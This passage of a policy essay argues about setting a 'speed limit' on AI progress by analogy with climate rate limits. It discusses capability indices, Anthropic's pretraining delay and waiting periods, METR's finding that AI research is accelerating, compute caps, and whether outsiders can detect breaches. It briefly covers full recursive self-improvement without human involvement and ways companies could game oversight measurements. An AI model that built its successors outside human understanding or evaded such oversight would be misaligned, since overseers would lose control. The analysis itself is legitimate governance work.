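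If the slowest institutions had to keep up, the tolerable rate would be close to zero. Elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Its slowness does harm, but aeroplanes still fly. As with trees, the length of a lag doesn't by itself show how much harm the lag does.

A better question is which institutions would cause serious harm by falling behind. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests an unusually narrow answer, the AI company itself. The company would assess how fast it could advance safely with its current processes and commit to going no faster, unless that meant falling behind a clearly less cautious competitor. A company can measure how long its own safety tests take far more easily than anyone can measure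 how long a whole society takes to respond. But a rate that leaves enough time for those tests may still be much too fast for hospitals or courts.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that early policy actions on AI were "at least a year out of step" with progress. A lag of exactly one year would make the present pace tolerable under either assumption about $m$. But his estimate is a minimum, and the AI Act took several times as long.

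### Which measure of progress

A limit of 4 or 8 points a year only has meaning on Epoch AI's scale. In the raw units of Epoch's method, the best models improve by about 0.6 a year on average. Changing the units does no harm if $m$ is converted to match, and the choice of units matters less than the choice of what to measure.

If governments wanted to return to the pace before reasoning models, they would have to slow progress on Epoch's index by more than half, from 14 points a year to 6. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. The same analysis found a speed-up of only 40% on a measure from the evaluation group METR, based on how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. Returning to the old pace on that measure would mean slowing progress by less than a third.

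*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computation used in notable training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods raise the effective growth to more than tenfold a year, and improvements made after the main training raise it to more than thirtyfold. These rates are about 0.65, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, so Nardo's limit of 0.2 would require progress to slow by a factor of three, five or seven. Nardo's definition counts gains from better methods, but his growth rate of 0.5 comes from a plot of computation alone, so the proposed limit is stricter than that rate suggests.

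An index of general capability also hides differences between skills, just as global mean temperature hides the faster warming of northern forests. A bank's security team has to keep up with AI progress in hacking, and a school with progress in essay writing. If hacking improves twice as fast as the index, a limit that is safe for the average skill lets hacking improve at twice the intended rate.

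Using a separate index for each danger would make the derivation more accurate, but it would lose the simplicity of a single number, which made 2°C easy to agree on.

### Whether capability is the right thing to limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, even if models improve quickly. Companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development".

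If they are right, the formula uses the wrong rate, because institutions have to keep up with the spread of AI, which is slower than the growth of its capabilities. Institutions also control part of that spread, whereas a forest can't delay its exposure to warming. A hospital that is slow to change its procedures is usually slow to adopt new software as well, so its use of AI grows at roughly the pace it can adapt.

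This argument is strong for hospitals but much weaker for criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. The pace of capability growth therefore matters much more directly for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

They still don't want governments to restrict powerful models. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would give little extra time. Three months at the recent pace is about 3.5 points, far less than the 20 or 40 in the worked example. They prefer what they call resilience, which includes paying people to find security flaws, checking orders for synthetic DNA, and helping hospitals and schools defend their computers.

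But resilience also depends on how fast institutions can act. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an American government slowed by veto points added over decades, and warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may later have to resort to harsher, less effective measures. They propose speeding up society's defences rather than slowing AI. If those defences can't be sped up, the case for a limit on AI remains, but so does their objection that restrictions can be evaded.

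MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a much larger mismatch, because they expect AI to take over a growing share of research and produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human thinking and institutional schedules would not speed up to match, which they call "asymmetric acceleration". They compare it to living through the last century's technological changes while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the ordinary pace, a law with a lag of 5.3 years would take effect after 53 years' worth of change, which is more than any plausible value of $m$ would cover.

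They do not conclude that the change should be slow at all times. They write that slowing it would give institutions more time to react, but that starting earlier might do the same if it spread the change over more years and lowered its peak rate. On this view, a limit on today's pace could backfire. Readers of Nardo's proposal raised the related concern that if chips kept improving while a limit held training runs back, someone who broke the limit could make a sudden leap, much like the rapid warming after an abrupt end to solar geoengineering.

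An earlier start also deprives institutions with long lags of years of preparation. It helps only if they learn more from living with AI than they would have achieved in those quieter years. That is plausible for companies and schools, which learn by using the technology, but less so for treaties, which MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say can take years to negotiate, even with help from very capable AI.

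### What institutions can do that trees can't

Trees spread into ground that has already become suitable, but legislators can write a law for the AI models they expect to exist when it takes effect. If their forecasts were perfect, the lag would no longer matter, and each law would only have to last until the next one.

Forecasts of the index are useful over short periods. Epoch's 90% interval for a record-setting model at the end of 2026 runs from about 166 to 176. But a forecaster who extended the trend for non-reasoning models in September 2024 would have expected a record of about 143 by June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162. That 19-point error would have used up almost all of a 20-point margin.

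Legislators also need to know what AI will do to society, which is harder to predict than test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 forecast what AI would look like by 2026. His predictions about the technology were very accurate, but those about its social effects mostly were not. Unlike trees, people can plan ahead, but this helps mainly over a year or two and for problems they already recognise.

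Institutions can also respond without a new law. In January 2026, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, an existing law on online platforms, to open an investigation into X over images linked to the company's AI tool Grok. Great tits similarly lay earlier in a warm spring without having to evolve. Using an existing law is fast, and it works as long as the old rules roughly fit the new problem.

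People can deliberately speed institutions up, so the formula can also be used to find the longest tolerable lag. At 14 points a year, that lag is 1.4 years if rules last for 20 points, or 2.9 years if they last for 40. The EU's ban on non-consensual sexual material meets both limits, while the AI Act as a whole meets neither. Institutions can apparently put narrow rules in place fast enough, but one quick ban is weak evidence of how a legislature would cope with dozens of new problems at once.

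AI could shorten the lag further. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that British and American civil servants who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public, and they suggest changing the rules and training staff now. If AI halved the time for every part of the EU's process except the year before enforcement, the lag would fall from 5.3 years to about 3.2. The tolerable rates would rise to about 6 and 13 points a year, both still below the recent pace. AI can help draft and compare laws, but it does little to shorten elections or the time companies get to comply.

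If better AI makes institutions faster, the tolerable rate rises as capabilities grow, and a figure derived from the lags of 2021 to 2026 will soon be too strict. The figure could instead become too lax if legislators have to deal with many more problems at once. Either way, someone would have to measure the lag again every few years.

Governments and companies could manipulate those measurements once a limit depended on them. A government that wanted slower AI development could delay its own laws so that the formula gave a stricter limit. A company that wanted faster development could lobby for a quick, weak law, which would shorten the measured lag without making anyone safer. A regulator measuring the lag would have to check whether each law worked, as well as when it took effect.

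## Rate limits, capability thresholds and pauses for AI

Governments with a reliable figure for the tolerable pace of AI would still have to decide what kind of rule to write. For the climate, they limited total warming, which gave them decades to act, instead of keeping a limit on the rate of warming that gave them no time. Most limits on AI so far also apply to a level, but several proposals from 2026 concern speed.

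In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". The AGGG made a similar argument about climate change, that warming should be slow enough for forests to adapt.

### The limits in use and on offer

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Laws tend to use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies from 10²⁶. Crossing these thresholds brings duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but doesn't oblige anyone to stop. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes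 training compute as a proxy regulators can use for a system's risk.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides the ways of slowing AI into input limits, which restrict resources such as computing power; safety gates, which hold up development until a model meets a standard; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. In climate terms, a safety gate is a level limit, a speed limit is a rate limit, and an input limit resembles a cap on annual emissions.

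*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, or capping the existential risk each company may create at about 1% a month. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by two of the group's members (Larsen and Dean, 2026), proposes letting companies use at most 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities. Amodei prefers a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors.

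| Limit | Kind | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act and SB 53 | Level, as a trigger for duties | 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations |
| Nardo's target of 2023 | Rate | Training compute grows by at most 58% a year |
| AI Futures Project's risk cap | Rate | About 1% existential risk per company per month |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | Input | 15% of computing power |
| AI Futures Project's age rule | Recurring delay | 9 months |
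| Amodei's proposal for legislation | Recurring delay | 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | Recurring delay | 14 days |
| Anthropic's training delay | Single delay | At least 6 weeks |

None of the proposals from 2026 sets a maximum rate of capability growth. The AI Futures Project comes closest. It proposes measuring capability with something like Epoch AI's index and tightening limits on computing power if progress is too fast, but it does not say how many points a year would be too fast.

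Its cap on risk has the same defect as the AGGG's limit, because neither bounds the total. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the combined chance of catastrophe would pass 40% after about 17 months and reach 66% after three years. The forecasters derived the monthly figure from a total risk of around 40%, which they thought the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. They call that monthly figure enormously high.

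### Anthropic's delays

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. The limit is meant to keep development short of what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

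Anthropic also chose on its own to delay its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

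A waiting period works as a speed limit only on the loop in which each model helps build the next. If every model had to wait for the one before it, a 60-day period would allow at most six cycles a year, and a 14-day period at most 26. Neither period limits how much a model may improve in one cycle.

### How six weeks became two or three days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7% of the delay itself. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

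The effect is small mainly because only pretraining stops. Researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, with help from the models they already have, so the run that starts in January can use what they learned in the meantime. By contrast, if the world emitted no carbon dioxide for six weeks and then returned to its old rate, it would use up its carbon budget six weeks later.

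Recurring waits would cause longer delays. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous.

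In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new AI model, but not much longer because research continues with the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

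All these figures depend on a model of events that have not happened yet, and two analyses that share that model are not independent evidence. If pretraining matters more to progress than the model assumes, a six-week delay will have a larger effect. But whatever the exact numbers, delaying one input once sets progress back a little and leaves its later pace almost unchanged.

Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company can give up much of its lead over its rivals while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

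### Whether anyone would see a breach in time

Demonstrating a modest breach of the AGGG's limit could take decades of temperature records. AI progresses fast enough that a change in its pace can be detected much sooner. The evaluation group METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

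Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR concluded that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

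One year of data was therefore enough to show that an acceleration was likely, but not whether it had passed a factor of two. That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The threshold is the closest thing to a rate limit that an AI developer now has, although it serves as a warning and doesn't cap the rate.

If METR is right, Anthropic was late to announce that it had met its early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of that report, it called a larger speed-up plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its review of the risk report (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models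 of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Nearly four months had passed since 15 July, equivalent to nearly eight months of progress at the old pace if research was moving twice as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that outsiders who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic uses internally.

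Outsiders also cannot check METR's reasoning in full. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, publishing evidence that AI development had exceeded a rate limit could speed it up further. Climate scientists do not have this problem. When Foster and Rahmstorf announced that warming had accelerated, their critics could reanalyse the same temperature data within months.

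Letting a government read the evidence in confidence would partly solve this problem, but the government would need a legal right to access. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, kept the power to redact, and midway through dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

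### Who could hold the pace down

A company can halt a training run at once, and nothing comparable to the ocean's stored heat keeps capabilities rising afterwards. In that respect the pace of AI is much easier to control than the rate of warming, but no single company sets that pace.

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If rivals kept their pace, the leading country could slow down for about that long before losing its lead. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, recounts Amodei's further argument that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

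Those replies justify a slowdown of months. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

Improvements in AI methods are harder to restrain than training runs. The AI Futures Project considers the extreme case in which a government makes companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. Companies could not train new frontier models, but people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might prepare and stockpile training data.

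Milder limits on computing power also require someone to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, with an independent auditor checking them. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, because much safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, so that a company that labelled capabilities work as safety research would pay for it alone but share the benefit with every competitor. Larsen's colleagues concede that companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant.

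### The search for an AI carbon budget

The carbon budget linked the 2°C limit to emissions in a simple way. Training compute is the obvious counterpart for AI. Regulators can count chips because they are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) described how governments and companies had begun to use computing power to govern AI.

But the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates imply that better training methods make each calculation at least 2.2 times as effective every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve in three years what now takes about 10²⁷. A carbon budget would be useless if each tonne of carbon dioxide caused more than twice as much warming as a tonne emitted the year before.

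METR's assessment provides more direct evidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a regulator who tracked only training compute would have missed it. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI doing more of the research.

Compute also doesn't add up the way emissions do. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether it comes from one power station or a thousand small boilers, but a thousand small training runs do not produce one large model. A company that steals a model, or trains its own on another model's answers, gains capability using a small fraction of the original compute.

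In AI, research knowledge is probably what accumulates most like carbon dioxide. It lasts, spreads between companies and raises the capability that everyone can reach. Nobody can measure it, but the computing power that companies use for research contributes to it and is measurable. This is a reason to prefer Larsen and Dean's cap to a limit on training runs alone.

Larsen and Dean's cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research, but the total is growing. In their example, cutting that share from 64% to 15% divides the amount by a little over four. If the company's total computing power grew 4.5-fold a year, as the compute in notable training runs has, research would regain its original amount in just under a year. A fixed percentage therefore tends to delay AI progress instead of permanently slowing its pace. Larsen and Dean estimate, on a different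 basis, that their cap would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year.

### A threshold and a speed limit together

The AGGG's rate limit was out of reach when the group proposed it. A limit that held Anthropic to its 2024 and 2025 pace would have the same problem, since by METR's estimate the company would have to halve its speed immediately. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids this problem because it requires very little of the company.

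Judging by the climate negotiations, governments will find it easier to adopt a capability threshold that no model has crossed. But the ministers who accepted the 2°C limit in 1996 expected it to bind their successors several decades later. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Officials who adopted that as a threshold might have to enforce it themselves, so they would lose most of the political comfort of a distant limit.

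A threshold alone also does not control how fast AI development approaches it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for dangerous models before slowing down to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than the driver thinks. By contrast, according to the AI Futures Project, a constant limit such as a fixed cap on research compute gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and capable models can help with safety research.

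WBGU dealt with a similar problem in its window by lowering the permitted rate of warming as the total approached 2°C. The same rule could apply to AI. Suppose regulators set the danger threshold 20 points above today's record on Epoch's index and allowed 14 points a year until 10 points remained. Under WBGU's square-root formula, the last 10 points would take about 17 months instead of nine. Slowing down near the threshold would give evaluators more time to notice that a model was about to cross it.

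The weakness of this design is that nobody knows where on the index the danger lies. If it were 10 points lower than regulators thought, developers would reach it at full speed. A combined window would still do better than either limit alone if the slowdown began well before the best guess of the danger point. The think tank IFP has proposed a simpler combination without an index. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research were dangerous, and once a threshold was crossed, companies would move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications.

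### The case against slowing down

The most obvious objection to limiting the pace of AI is that it would delay benefits such as the faster economic growth and new cures that IFP lists. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Anyone who proposes a limit has to accept that some people will die of diseases that faster progress would have cured in time.

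The blogger wolajacy (2026) fears a much larger loss in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that rapid progress depends on a wave of investment that would not return after a pause, so a pause would probably become a long AI winter. If so, Yohe's argument for starting with a strict climate target fails for AI, because it relied on being able to relax the target later at little cost. KatjaGrace (2026) had argued against such fears earlier that month in *Live disagreements with people around me*, saying that a technology with such large benefits is unlikely to be forgotten and that regulating too much would do only a tiny fraction of the harm of regulating too little. The fear about investment is much more persuasive against a long halt than against a waiting period, which lets companies go on selling their models and training new ones.

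Leicht thinks pacing could even protect the industry, because if AI advances fast enough to frighten politicians, they may shut down laboratories or ban new models. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* makes a related case for preparing early, although it describes the likely size of the acceleration as poorly understood.

Nobody derived the figures of 14 days, nine months and 15% from a measured capacity to adapt, so critics can also object that they look more exact than the reasoning behind them. But Lifland estimated the expected effects of a stricter and a looser setting of the same rule, which the AGGG never did, so people can argue about how much delay is worth having. Deciding case by case, through reviews of each model's safety, would still involve guesswork. Westover expects such reviews to rest on unprincipled judgements made under heavy pressure to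 let development continue.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Amodei would slow AI development too little. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 km per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI becomes dangerous at a certain capability, as corals bleach at a certain temperature, then reaching it later helps only if people use the time to make that capability safe.

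Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would provide about four months of that extra time, and Anthropic's 14-day period a little over one month.
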